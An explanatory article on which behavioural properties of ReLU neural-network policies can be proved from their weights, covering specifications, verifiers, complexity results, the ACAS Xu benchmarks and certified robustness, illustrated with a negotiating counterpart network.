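# Which behavioral properties of a neural network policy can be checked from its weights

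## What it means to check a property from the weights

Neural network verification is the branch of computer science concerned with proving how a trained neural network will behave. Much of it deals with aircraft, robots and image recognition, but the same question comes up between agents. Suppose two agents are about to agree on how to divide some money, and one of them, the counterpart, gives the other the exact value of every weight in its decision-making network, plus the wiring that determines what each weight multiplies. The other agent can then run a private copy of the counterpart on any offer it can think of.

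Before it signs, an agent that has its counterpart's weights usually needs to establish a statement about offers it has not tried, such as "the counterpart will sign whenever our demands are close". The weights are in one sense complete knowledge of the counterpart, but they do not automatically give a proof of such a statement, which covers infinitely many cases. Whether a proof is feasible depends on the statement, the size of the network, and whether somebody built the network to resist inspection.

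All of this assumes that the counterpart runs the weights it handed over, which requires separate evidence. Even then, proofs about a network normally treat its weights as exact real numbers, while a computer rounds as it calculates. For example, in double-precision arithmetic that rounds downward, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 equals 0 if the machine works from left to right and 1 if it subtracts first. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that exploit such differences to behave one way in exact arithmetic and another way on a particular machine, and these misled every verification program they tested. A proof applies to the counterpart's network only if rounding cannot change the property being checked.

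### A policy small enough to check by hand

A policy is a function that maps an agent's observations, and any memory it keeps, to an action or a probability distribution over actions. The policies considered here are neural networks. Verification researchers know ReLU networks best, which consist of layers of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and applies the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, describes ReLU as a switch that is either on or off. The last layer often omits ReLU and outputs the weighted sums plus their constants.

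Two neurons are enough for a usable example. Let x1 and x2 be the amounts, in dollars, that the two agents demand from a common pot. Then

ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1) = |x1 − x2|.

If x1 is larger, the first neuron passes on the difference and the second outputs zero; if x2 is larger, the reverse happens. Either way, the output is the gap between the demands. This becomes a policy once we add a rule that the counterpart signs if the output is at most 10 and otherwise walks away.

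A glance at the weights reveals what a network computes only in the simplest cases. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) compares two networks, each with three ReLU neurons. The first returns exactly the larger of its two inputs. The second has the same shape but less tidy weights, such as 0.33 and −0.1. It returns 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, 9.026 for 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93, so it seems to return approximately the larger input. But for 100 and 0, it returns 107.9.

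### Specifications and verifiers

To prove something about a policy, you first need a specification, which is a formal statement of the property. It usually says that for every input in one set, called the input region, the output lies in another set. Albarghouthi gives the example of a robot's controller that must not choose "right" in any state with an obstacle to the robot's right. For the two-neuron counterpart, a useful specification would be that the output is at most 10 for every x1 and x2 between 45 and 55, so that the counterpart signs. The input region is then a square with sides of ten dollars.

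A counterexample is an allowed input on which the specification fails. This specification has none, but raising the top of the range from 55 to 60 would create many, such as demands of 60 and 45, which leave a gap of 15.

A verifier is a program that takes a network and a specification and tries to prove the specification or find a counterexample. It may also answer "unknown". A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if it always settles the question given enough time. Soundness allows an agent to rely on a claimed proof. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. It is harder to build a sound verifier that usually gives a definite answer.

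### Running, searching and proving

An agent that holds the weights can run the network on inputs of its choice. It can also search for a violation, using earlier results to pick inputs where the specification might fail. Safety engineers call this falsification, and *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss et al., 2020) covers versions that need only a simulator and no access to the system's internals. The search can be faster with the weights, because the agent can use them to compute which small change to the input moves the output toward a violation. Alternatively, the agent can try to prove that the region contains no violations.

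If a search finds one counterexample, the specification is false, and anyone can confirm this with a single run. Failing to find one doesn't prove that the specification holds, so a program that returns "true" because its search found no violations is not sound, however long it searched.

A network can pass a million random tests and still violate its specification, as the two-neuron counterpart shows. If the top of the range is 55.001 instead of 55, the specification is false, because demands of 55.001 and 45 leave a gap of 10.001 and the counterpart walks away. The inputs that violate it lie in two triangles at opposite corners of the square, with short sides of 0.001, and together they take up about one hundred-millionth of its area. If the network is run on a million inputs drawn evenly at random from the square, there is a 99% chance that the counterpart signs every time.

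If the counterpart refuses none of a million sampled offers, we can say with 95% confidence that it refuses fewer than about 3 in a million offers drawn the same way. That is enough for some purposes. But agents choose their offers, and one that stands to gain from a breakdown can deliberately seek out the rare offers that the counterpart would refuse.

More runs would not close the gap in principle. Take any million test inputs and put their values of x1 in order. Between two neighboring values there is some empty strip, from a to a + 2h. Three extra neurons, combined as

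ReLU(x1 − a) − 2·ReLU(x1 − a − h) + ReLU(x1 − a − 2h),

give zero everywhere outside the strip and a triangular bump inside it. Multiply the bump by a large enough weight, add it to the output, and the new network agrees with the old one on all million tests while refusing every offer near the middle of the strip. Those test results cannot tell the two networks apart. The weights differ, though, and a proof has to start from them.

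### How hard a question can be

Computer scientists classify problems by how fast the work of solving them grows as the problem gets bigger. The class P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains that this means the time for n objects grows no faster than n^k for some fixed k. By contrast, when a method takes 2^n steps, each added object doubles the work.

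NP contains the yes-or-no problems where a "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, whether or not anyone can find that proof quickly. Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Checking a proposed list is easy, but nobody knows a way to find one that is significantly faster than trying all the groups. coNP contains the problems where a "no" has a short proof. "Is Facebook free of such groups?" is a coNP question because a list of 300 mutual friends proves that the answer is no. Nobody knows a short proof of "yes" that works in general. The hardest problems in the two classes are called NP-complete and coNP-complete, and a fast method for any one of them would yield a fast method for all the others.

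A counterexample is a short proof that a network violates a specification, but there may be no comparably short proof that the network satisfies it. For ReLU networks, deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, so deciding whether the specification holds is coNP-complete.

Most researchers believe that P and NP differ, in which case no NP-complete problem has a polynomial-time method, but as of December 2026 no one has proved it. Many results in the field also relied on a stronger conjecture about 3-SAT, the standard NP-complete problem, which asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies a logical formula made of three-part clauses. The conjecture was that 3-SAT needs 2^(cn) steps for some constant c above zero. OpenAI disproved it in October 2026 with an algorithm that Fortnow describes in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The algorithm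 beats that bound but is still far from polynomial, and it does not carry over to NP problems in general. An NP-complete problem therefore doesn't necessarily take 2^n steps, and some instances of it may be easy. Fortnow points out that P and NP could differ while existing solvers work fine on the problems people care about.

A problem is undecidable if no algorithm can settle it in every case, however long it runs. The standard example is whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop. Running the program will show that it stops if it does, but a program still running after a year might stop the next day. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no other method works for all programs either, and faster computers don't change this.

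### Why a single pass is decidable

A fixed ReLU network runs each layer once to turn an input into an output. There are infinitely many possible inputs, but they can be divided into finitely many groups for checking because each neuron has only two modes: it either outputs zero or passes on its weighted sum unchanged.

For a given input, each neuron in a ReLU network is either on and copies its value, or off and outputs zero. For all inputs with the same on/off pattern, the network computes the same weighted sum of the input values plus a constant. Each neuron's on or off condition is then a linear inequality in the input values, so the inputs that share a pattern form a convex polyhedron, a region with flat sides. *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks* (2019) proves both facts for networks of any depth, with one inequality per hidden neuron.

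On each piece, the specification can be checked by linear programming, which finds the largest value a weighted sum can take subject to a list of linear inequalities. Each linear program can be solved in polynomial time. Checking every pattern this way determines whether the network satisfies the specification.

The two-neuron counterpart has four patterns to check. When the first neuron is on and the second is off, x1 is the larger demand and the output is x1 − x2, which reaches at most 10 in the 45-to-55 square, at (55, 45). Swapping the neurons gives 10 again, at (45, 55). If both are off, the demands are equal and the output is 0. Both can't be on, since each demand would have to exceed the other. So no output in the square is above 10, which proves that the counterpart always signs. If the top of the range is 55.001 instead, the same calculation gives a maximum of 10.001 and the demands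 that produce it, a counterexample that the million random runs very probably missed.

Bollig proves a more general result by translating ReLU networks into linear real arithmetic, a logic of weighted sums, comparisons, "and", "or", "not", "for every" and "there exists". An algorithm can decide whether any statement in this logic is true. In the translation, either a neuron's sum is at most zero and it outputs zero, or its sum is positive and it outputs the sum. The properties that can be checked this way include ones that compare two inputs (does a loan decision stay the same if only the applicant's gender changes?) or two networks (does the counterpart's updated version choose as the old one did?). The translation depends on the ReLU, because a network with smoothly curved activation functions can't be divided into finitely many flat pieces in this way.

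A decidable property can still take too much computation to check in practice. A network with n neurons can have up to 2^n patterns. For 300 neurons, a tiny network by current standards, that is about 2 × 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

The figure of 2^300 patterns is an upper limit, and many networks have far fewer. If the 300 neurons sit in one layer and read only two inputs, each neuron switches on or off along a straight line. 300 lines cut a plane into at most 45,151 pieces, which an ordinary laptop can work through. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) makes a related argument for deeper networks. But the number of pieces is this small because there are only two inputs. If each of the 300 neurons had its own input, all 2^300 patterns would occur, and a policy that observes a camera image has thousands of inputs. *Hyperlyve*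 (2026), which presents a verifier that lists the pieces, states that even counting them for a network with one hidden layer is at least as hard as the problems in NP.

Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, trace the difficulty to not knowing which on/off pattern of the ReLU neurons to check. Given the right pattern, one linear program can confirm a violation. If the number of ReLU neurons stays below a fixed limit, the whole problem can be solved in polynomial time, however many inputs there are.

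### Four separate obstacles

One reason an agent with the weights may fail to get its proof is that the computation would take too long, even though the specification is clear and an algorithm exists. Better algorithms and smaller networks reduce the time needed.

A question about a single pass through a ReLU network is always decidable. A question about a policy's behavior can be undecidable when the policy acts over an unlimited number of steps and its memory or surroundings feed earlier outputs back in as inputs. Better hardware cannot make such a question decidable, but restricting the policy or the question may.

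Someone can also choose a network's weights to conceal a behavior. The three-neuron bump is a crude example, since it takes only a few neurons among millions and has no effect on inputs outside a very thin strip. A counterpart with something to hide can deliberately choose a network that is especially hard to check, even if ordinary training might never produce one.

The last obstacle is that the agent may be unable to write down what it wants proved. Bollig remarks that if people could state mathematically which pictures show a dog, they would probably not need a neural network to recognize one. Albarghouthi sides with those who think specification is harder than verification. "Signs whenever the demands differ by at most 10" is already an inequality, but even an infinitely fast verifier could not start on "bargains in good faith" until somebody said which outputs, on which inputs, would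 count as bad faith.

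## Properties over a bounded set of inputs, and what they tell a counterpart

Some properties are easy to state formally. Bollig gives the example of an image classifier whose answer stays the same when a picture changes very slightly. Researchers call this local robustness.

Take an input x0 and a radius ε. A network is locally robust at x0 with radius ε if it makes the same decision at every input x that satisfies

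|x_i − x0_i| ≤ ε for every coordinate i.

These inputs form a box centered on x0 with sides of length 2ε. A network that chooses among several options usually scores each one, so the property can be written as a few inequalities: the option with the highest score at x0 must score higher than each of the others everywhere in the box.

The two-neuron counterpart signs if the demands differ by at most 10. Moving each demand by ε can widen the gap by 2ε, so at demands of 50 and 50 the counterpart is locally robust for every radius up to 5. At 52 and 48, the limit is 3. At 55 and 45, it isn't robust for any radius above zero, because any increase in the gap makes it refuse. This isn't a defect, because any policy that signs some offers and refuses others over a continuous range has a border between the two where it can't be robust. Only a policy that gives every offer the same answer can be robust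 everywhere.

### Other properties of the same form

Local robustness is one specification that ties an input set to an output set. Another is an output limit, such as a cap on the price a buyer's network will offer. A third is an if-then rule. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe a set of these rules from Collins Aerospace for networks that estimate how long an aircraft component will last. Whenever the sensor readings lie in certain ranges, the estimate must lie in a certain range.

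Monotonicity means that raising an input never lowers the output. In a negotiation this may be more useful than robustness, since it can express that a counterpart who accepts an offer would also accept a better one. The property concerns two inputs at once, so the verifier places two copies of the network side by side and treats them as one, which doubles the number of neurons it must handle. The input set contains all pairs of offers in which the second is at least as good as the first, and the output set contains all pairs of scores in which the second is at least as high. Comparing two different networks works the same way, with the new version's weights in the second copy.

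This form suits proof for several reasons. Because the input region is bounded, a verifier can calculate lower and upper bounds on each neuron's sum. If the sum can't change sign in the region, the neuron is always on or always off there, and the verifier doesn't have to consider both cases. Linear inequalities describe both the input set and the output set, so checking a single on/off pattern remains a linear program. The property also concerns only the network, so the verifier doesn't need a model of a market, an aircraft or another agent.

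### The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks

The original example of checking a policy in this way is ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its developers first stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was a concern for certified aircraft hardware. They then explored replacing the table with neural networks that need less than 3 megabytes. Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) points out that such tests can't rule out faults between the tested points.

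The advice depends on seven quantities. The designers divided two of them, the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, into five and nine values, and trained a separate network for each of the 45 combinations. Each network reads the remaining five:

- the distance to the other aircraft, called the intruder
- the angle at which the intruder lies
- the intruder's heading relative to one's own
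- one's own speed
- the intruder's speed

Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six layers and gives a score to each of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3.

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks and checked them with their verifier, Reluplex. The table shows seven of them, with total computing times.

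| Property | Requirement, in words | Result in 2017 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500 | Proved for 41 networks, timed out on 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| 2 | Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | Proved for 1 network, refuted for 35 | 23 hours |
| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | Proved for 42 networks | 8 hours |
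| 6 | Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | Proved for 1 network | 50 hours |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | Timed out on 1 network | – |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | Refuted for 1 network | 11 hours |
| 9 | Nearby intruder after "weak right": switch to "strong left" | Proved for 1 network | 28 hours |

The counterexample to property 8 exposed a real disagreement between the network and the original table, and the team planned to retrain the network. For property 2, the other refuted property, the specification was at fault. The team decided the behavior was acceptable because the networks tend to repeat the previous advisory even when the intruder is far away.

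The wording of a property can also suggest broader coverage than the proof provides. Property 6 covers only intruders 12,000 to 62,000 feet away, more than 40 degrees off the nose, and flying within 0.3 degrees of the exactly opposite direction, though its wording suggests that it covers every distant intruder. The heading condition alone excludes 99.9% of possible headings. Property 7 allows every angle and the full range of speeds and distances, so its region is about 2,000 times as large. An agent that receives a proof about a counterpart should therefore read the inequalities rather than rely on the summary.

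Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness at five arbitrary points of one network. For one point, Reluplex proved robustness within a radius of 0.01 in 6 seconds, but took four hours for a radius of 0.1. For another, it proved robustness within a radius of 0.025 and found a counterexample at 0.05. They also used two copies of a network to check whether any two similar inputs get similar scores, but could prove this only for small networks.

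Such checks have since become much faster. The 2025 competition used the same ten properties and applied the first four to all 45 networks, for a total of 186 questions. Kaulen and colleagues report that three verifiers settled every question, including property 7, within a limit of about two minutes each, proving 139 and refuting 47. Many of the proofs took the verifier α,β-CROWN about eight seconds, including about six seconds of start-up time. Part of the gain comes from newer hardware. Checking property 6, which once took 50 hours, is now a worked example for users of commercial software, in MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*.

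Verifiers can now also check monotonicity on networks of this kind, though the property may not hold. In 50 such checks reported in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), α,β-CROWN found a counterexample every time.

These results cover one advisory at a time. Whether a series of advisories keeps two aircraft apart depends on the aircraft as well as the network.

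### Certified accuracy

A network can be locally robust and still give wrong outputs. A counterpart that refuses every offer is locally robust at every input, for any radius. A classifier that mistakes a particular dog for a cat may make the same mistake on every similar picture, in which case a verifier can prove that it does.

For this reason, researchers usually report certified accuracy, which is the share of labeled test examples for which a verifier proves that the network gives the correct label throughout the box. Ordinary accuracy is the share the network labels correctly when the examples are unchanged. A common test uses CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes. Each color value runs from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/255, so a radius of 2/255 lets every value change by up to two steps.

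*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) compares several ways of training networks for this test. The table gives some of its figures for CIFAR-10.

| Radius | Training method | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Adversarial training only | 88.7% | about 0% |
| 2/255 | Interval bounds only | 67.5% | 56.0% |
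| 2/255 | AD-CERT (combined) | 79.2% | 65.1% |
| 8/255 | Adversarial training only | 73.6% | about 0% |
| 8/255 | Interval bounds only | 48.5% | 35.3% |
| 8/255 | AD-CERT (combined) | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| 8/255 | SortNet (special architecture) | 54.8% | 40.4% |

Adversarial training uses images that an attack program has altered to fool the network. After this training, a strong attack with a perturbation size of 2/255 failed on 72% of the test images, so the network may well be robust at most of them. But when Melis and colleagues ran a verifier with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, it could not prove robustness for any of the first ten.

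Training for certification makes proofs easier by lowering an upper bound on the worst error anywhere in the box. Interval bound propagation, the usual way to compute this bound, tracks only the lowest and highest possible value of each neuron. In the two-neuron counterpart, with both demands between 45 and 55, each neuron outputs between 0 and 10, so adding the ranges gives an upper bound of 20 on the output. The true maximum is 10 because the two neurons are never on together, which the separate ranges don't reflect.

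Penalizing the network during training whenever this loose limit is too high pushes the weights toward values that make the limit tighter and the output less sensitive to small changes in the input. This makes the network easier to verify, but it also restricts what the network can learn, including some detail that would have helped it tell the classes apart. AD-CERT reduces this trade-off by combining the interval penalty with training on attacked images, where the network learns to imitate an adversarially trained one. On another image collection, Melis and colleagues gradually reduced the weight of the interval penalty. Ordinary accuracy rose, while certified accuracy rose at first and then collapsed.

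SortNet avoids part of the problem with an architecture whose output cannot change by more than its input does. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes methods of this type as the undisputed leaders at 8/255. Even so, the best certified accuracy in the table at that radius is about 40%, for a network that classifies 55% of unaltered images correctly.

An agent's ability to prove properties of a counterpart's network can depend as much on how the network was trained as on its size. A counterpart that wants others to be able to check its network can train it for certification, but the network will make worse decisions as a result.

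### Outside the box

A CIFAR-10 image consists of 32 × 32 pixels with three color values each, or 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. A box of radius 1/255 has sides of 2/255, so it fills

(2/255)^3072 ≈ 10^−6468

of the input space. A million certificates around a million different images would cover at most 10^−6462 of it. Local robustness at sampled inputs therefore says almost nothing about the rest of the space.

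One box still contains far more images than anyone could test. If the image file stores each color value in steps of 1/255, the box allows up to three values for each of the 3,072 numbers, or up to about 10^1466 images.

Nearly all of the input space is static that no camera would produce, but ordinary photographs also fall outside the boxes. Moving a detailed picture sideways by a single pixel will usually change many values by more than 1/255. The static matters too, because another agent that chooses the inputs may well send it.

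When a network has few input variables, bounded checks can cover every possible input. If the two-neuron counterpart takes two demands from 0 to 100 as input, 100 squares with sides of 10 cover every possible pair. Property 7 of ACAS Xu is a single specification that covers practically every input its network can receive.

Whoever writes the specification also chooses the radius. One benchmark in the 2025 competition tests whether networks still recognize objects in a room after the camera moves, and Kaulen and colleagues give a hundredth of a millimeter as an example of the movement allowed. For another set of networks, used for power grids, the designers adjusted the radius according to how easily a standard attack could find a violation. Such choices are useful for testing verifiers, but they don't show which changes will occur in use.

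A single radius also requires a common scale for different inputs. MathWorks's scaling for ACAS Xu divides distances by 60,261 feet and angles by a full circle, so a radius of 0.1 means about 6,000 feet and 36 degrees. In a negotiation, the scale would determine how many dollars are treated as equivalent to a day's delay.

Small numerical changes are rarely the ones that matter to an agent dealing with a counterpart. The agent may want to know what the counterpart will do if a rival makes a better offer, if a payment arrives late, or if the same terms come from somebody else. It can't learn this from a proof that the counterpart's decision stays the same under a one-dollar change to each of a thousand past offers. If-then rules and monotonicity over wide ranges are more informative, provided that each input has a meaning of its own, as a price, date or distance does, unlike a pixel value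 or one number in an encoded sentence.

The competition's safeNLP set tests whether a classifier handles different wordings of the same sentence correctly. One of its two small classifiers must recognize when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot, and the other deals with medical questions. The designers reworded each sentence in several ways, used a separate language model to turn every version into a list of 30 numbers, and took the smallest box that contained all the versions. Kaulen and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN proved the classification correct throughout 433 of 1,080 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 647. A counterexample is also a list of 30 numbers, and there may be no sentence that produces it. A proof covers only the inputs inside the box, and the next user's wording may fall outside it.

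## Why exact checking is intractable in the worst case

Today's verifiers can answer each ACAS Xu question within minutes, but no known method is that fast on every ReLU network, and none exists unless P = NP. A network built from copies of the two-neuron counterpart is enough to prove this last point.

### A network that measures cuts

Take a graph, which is a set of points called vertices, with edges joining some pairs of them. Give the network one input x_i between 0 and 1 for each vertex. For each edge between vertices i and j, add the two neurons that together compute |x_i − x_j|. The output is the sum over all edges:

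g(x) = Σ [ReLU(x_i − x_j) + ReLU(x_j − x_i)] = Σ |x_i − x_j|.

A counterpart that deals with many parties at once might use such a network to add up the gaps between certain pairs of demands, and walk away if the total reaches some number k.

A cut divides the vertices into two groups, and its size is the number of edges between the groups. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) points out that the largest output of this network equals the size of the graph's maximum cut.

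If every input except x_i is fixed, each edge at vertex i contributes a V-shaped function of x_i, and all other edges contribute a constant. A sum of V-shaped functions reaches its maximum over a range at one of the ends, so x_i can be moved to either 0 or 1 without lowering the output. Repeating this for each input makes every input 0 or 1. Each edge then adds 1 if its two vertices have different values and 0 if they have the same value, so the output is the number of edges between the vertices at 0 and the vertices at 1, which is the size of a cut.

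A triangle has three vertices and three edges, so its network has three inputs and six neurons. The inputs 0, 1 and 0 give an output of 2. No choice of zeros and ones gives 3, because two of the three vertices must share a value. The maximum is therefore 2. Fractional inputs can also give 2 (0, 0.4 and 1 give 0.4 + 0.6 + 1 = 2) but can't exceed it.

There are four ways to divide three vertices into two groups, and 2^99, or about 6 × 10^29, ways to divide 100. Deciding whether a graph has a cut of at least k edges is NP-complete, and a fast verifier could solve this problem if we wrote down the network and checked whether some input brings the output to k. Finding an input that reaches a given output is therefore NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

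An agent that wants a deal usually needs to know that the output stays below k on every input, so the counterpart never walks away. Checking this is coNP-hard because it amounts to proving that the graph has no cut of size k or more.

Only finding the highest output is hard. The lowest output is 0, which the network gives when all inputs are equal. Even if the agent adds linear conditions on the inputs, a single linear program finds the minimum, because the output is a convex function.

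### The proof and its repairs

To be NP-complete, the problem must also lie in NP, which means every violation must have a short proof that can be checked quickly. For the cut network, the cut is such a proof. For networks in general, the obvious choice is the violating input, which Katz and colleagues used when they stated the result in 2017. But inputs are real numbers, and an input with an astronomical number of digits can't be checked quickly. The 2017 argument put no limit on how many digits a violating input might need.

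Sälzer and Lange avoided the problem in 2021 by using the neurons' on/off pattern as the proof, since it takes only one bit per neuron and can be checked with one linear program. In a longer version, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), they also derived the missing limit on input length. If any input violates the specification, then one does whose length is polynomial in the size of the network and the specification, so the input itself can serve as the proof, as originally proposed.

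The 2017 hardness proof had a flaw too. It translated 3-SAT formulas into networks, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Because an input could also be 0.4, the network needed a small component to rule out everything but 0 and 1, at least approximately. Sälzer and Lange showed that the component let through every value from 0 to 1. They replaced it with

ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2,

which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. Katz and colleagues made a different repair in the extended version of their own paper.

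Sälzer and Lange then showed that networks can be hard to check even with one hidden layer and one output. A separate construction with eight layers shows that checking can also be hard when every weight and constant is zero, a fixed negative number or a fixed positive number, whatever those two numbers are. The cut network meets both conditions at once, with one hidden layer, one output and no weights other than −1, 0 and 1. Rounding a network's weights to a handful of values, as engineers do to save memory, therefore doesn't guarantee that the network is easy to check.

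### Smaller boxes and narrower networks

Shrinking the input region often makes a proof much faster, as it did for ACAS Xu, but it doesn't help with every network. If all inputs of the cut network range over the same interval of length 0.001, the difference between any two inputs is at most 0.001. The largest output is then 0.001 times the maximum cut, so finding it is still as hard as finding the maximum cut. A designer can move the construction to a box around any chosen point by adding a constant inside each neuron.

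In *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) prove more generally that verification is hard for every input region that contains a ball, however small, even with one hidden layer and one output. They conclude that the difficulty comes from the ReLU layer, not the region.

*Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows that checking is NP-complete even for networks of width 4, meaning four neurons in each hidden layer. Older hardness proofs didn't apply to deep networks this narrow because they used at least one neuron for each true-or-false variable. At width 1, checking takes polynomial time, because the output can only rise or only fall as the input increases, in a manageable number of straight pieces. The complexity at widths 2 and 3 is still unknown when the input can be any number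 from 0 to 1.

The network has just one input, so the proof must encode the values of all the variables in a single number. The number is written in base 4, using only the digits 1 (true) and 3 (false). For example, true, false, true becomes 0.131 in base 4, which is 29/64. Numbers that start with 1 lie between 1/4 and 1/2, and those that start with 3 lie between 3/4 and 1. ReLU networks compute only continuous functions, so the network needs the gap between these ranges to change from one answer to the other. Binary would leave no gap, because the first binary digit changes abruptly at 1/2.

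The layers then read the digits one by one and test the clauses of the formula. Most numbers between 0 and 1 aren't valid codes, but a verifier has to consider them too. So the network first uses two neurons per layer to compute an error that is zero only very close to the 2^n valid codes for n variables. After that, it keeps four numbers: the code, a record of the clauses so far, an intermediate result and the error.

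In November, *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) reached the same conclusion for a single pass in a different way. It uses width-4 networks that can simulate any computer program when run repeatedly on their own output. If the number of runs has no limit, questions about such a network become undecidable.

The one-input construction depends on exact arithmetic. A double-precision number holds 53 binary digits, enough for about 26 variables in this code, and a computer can try all 2^26 (about 67 million) combinations. Formulas with more variables need a more precise input than double precision allows. The cut network doesn't need this precision, because its largest output always occurs where every input is 0 or 1.

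### Approximate answers and smooth activations

An agent may not need the exact maximum, and for the cut network a rough answer is easy to get. If you assign each vertex to one of the two groups by flipping a coin, you separate half the edges on average, so the maximum is between half the number of edges and the full number.

One more neuron removes this option. Let the new output be

ReLU(g(x) − (k − 1)).

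If the graph has a cut of size k, the largest output is at least 1. Otherwise it is 0. Any estimate guaranteed to be within a fixed factor of the truth, even a factor of a million, has to distinguish zero from a positive number, so it solves the cut problem. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) proves that estimating the maximum within any factor is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer. Bournez and colleagues show that it can also be NP-hard to estimate the lowest output of a width-4 network to within a constant absolute error.

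Some fast methods give a valid upper limit on a network's output, but the limit isn't guaranteed to be close to the true maximum. In the triangle network, each of the six neurons outputs between 0 and 1, so interval bounds give an upper limit of 6, while the true maximum is 2. That limit is enough to show that the output stays below 7.

Replacing ReLU, which has a sharp corner at zero, with a smooth activation function can make exact checking harder. Wurm (2023), in *Complexity of Reachability Problems in Neural Networks*, shows that exact checking is NP-hard for almost all suitable activations. For the exponential function and several S-shaped functions, it is at least as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers, a problem that is NP-hard and may lie outside NP. For tanh, a common S-shaped activation, it is not known whether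 an algorithm for exact checking exists.

The usual remedy is to allow some tolerance. The verifier must answer "yes" if some input brings the output within distance δ of the forbidden set, and "no" if every output stays more than 2δ away. Either answer is acceptable in between. Bournez and colleagues prove that this version of the problem is NP-complete for tanh and the other common smooth activations at a width of only six neurons.

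### Random noise on the weights

A network might be hard to check because of exact coincidences among its weights, which ordinary training would be unlikely to produce. The simplex method, a standard way to solve linear programs, is a well-known precedent. It takes exponential time on certain contrived examples, but adding a little random noise to the numbers in any example makes the expected time polynomial. Smoothed analysis, the study of running time under such noise, helps explain why the method works so well in practice.

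Soltanalian shows that the same doesn't hold for ReLU verification. The proof translates a 3-SAT formula into a network with four neurons per clause. Each of a clause's three parts has a value ℓ, which is 1 if true and 0 if false. For each part, one neuron computes ReLU(ℓ − 1/2), with output weight 2/3. The fourth neuron computes ReLU(L − 1/3), where L is the average of the three values, with output weight −1.

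| True parts in the clause | First three neurons add | Fourth neuron subtracts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

So the output is one third of the number of satisfied clauses. Allowing inputs between 0 and 1 doesn't raise the maximum output, because rounding each input to 0 or 1 never lowers the output.

The noise adds a separate random amount, with a standard deviation of 2^−11 (about 0.0005), to every weight and constant. This could easily change the answer if the two cases differed by a single clause. Soltanalian therefore starts from the stronger theorem that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from formulas in which every assignment fails at least a tenth of the clauses. With 6,000 clauses, the largest output is 2,000 in the first case and at most 1,800 in the second. A specification limit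 of 1,900 leaves a margin of at least 100 on either side. The noise typically shifts the output by less than 60, and the chance that it changes the answer is at most e^(−m/8) for m clauses.

A verifier that was fast on average after the noise would therefore solve 3-SAT. Unless randomized algorithms can solve all problems in NP in polynomial time, no exact verifier is fast in this sense on every network, so small random changes to a network are not enough to avoid the hard cases.

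The proof depends on the large margin. In a numerical test that kept the margin fixed as the network grew, the amount of noise guaranteed to leave the answer unchanged fell roughly in inverse proportion to the network's size. For specifications with a narrow margin, adding noise may replace the hard question with a different one. Whatever the margin, noise wouldn't help the agent, because a proof about a perturbed copy of the counterpart's network isn't a proof about the network itself.

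### Few inputs

Many policies, such as the ACAS Xu networks, take only a few inputs. One layer of 300 neurons can divide the input space into as many as 45,151 pieces with two inputs, about 20 billion with five, and more than 10^18 with ten. The number of pieces grows at most in proportion to n^(hd) for n neurons per layer, h hidden layers and d inputs.

If h and d are fixed, this is a polynomial in n, so listing the pieces and solving a linear program on each takes polynomial time. But the exponent depends on d, the number of inputs. A better method would confine d to a separate factor that doesn't depend on the network's size, so that each extra input would multiply the time by the same amount for large and small networks.

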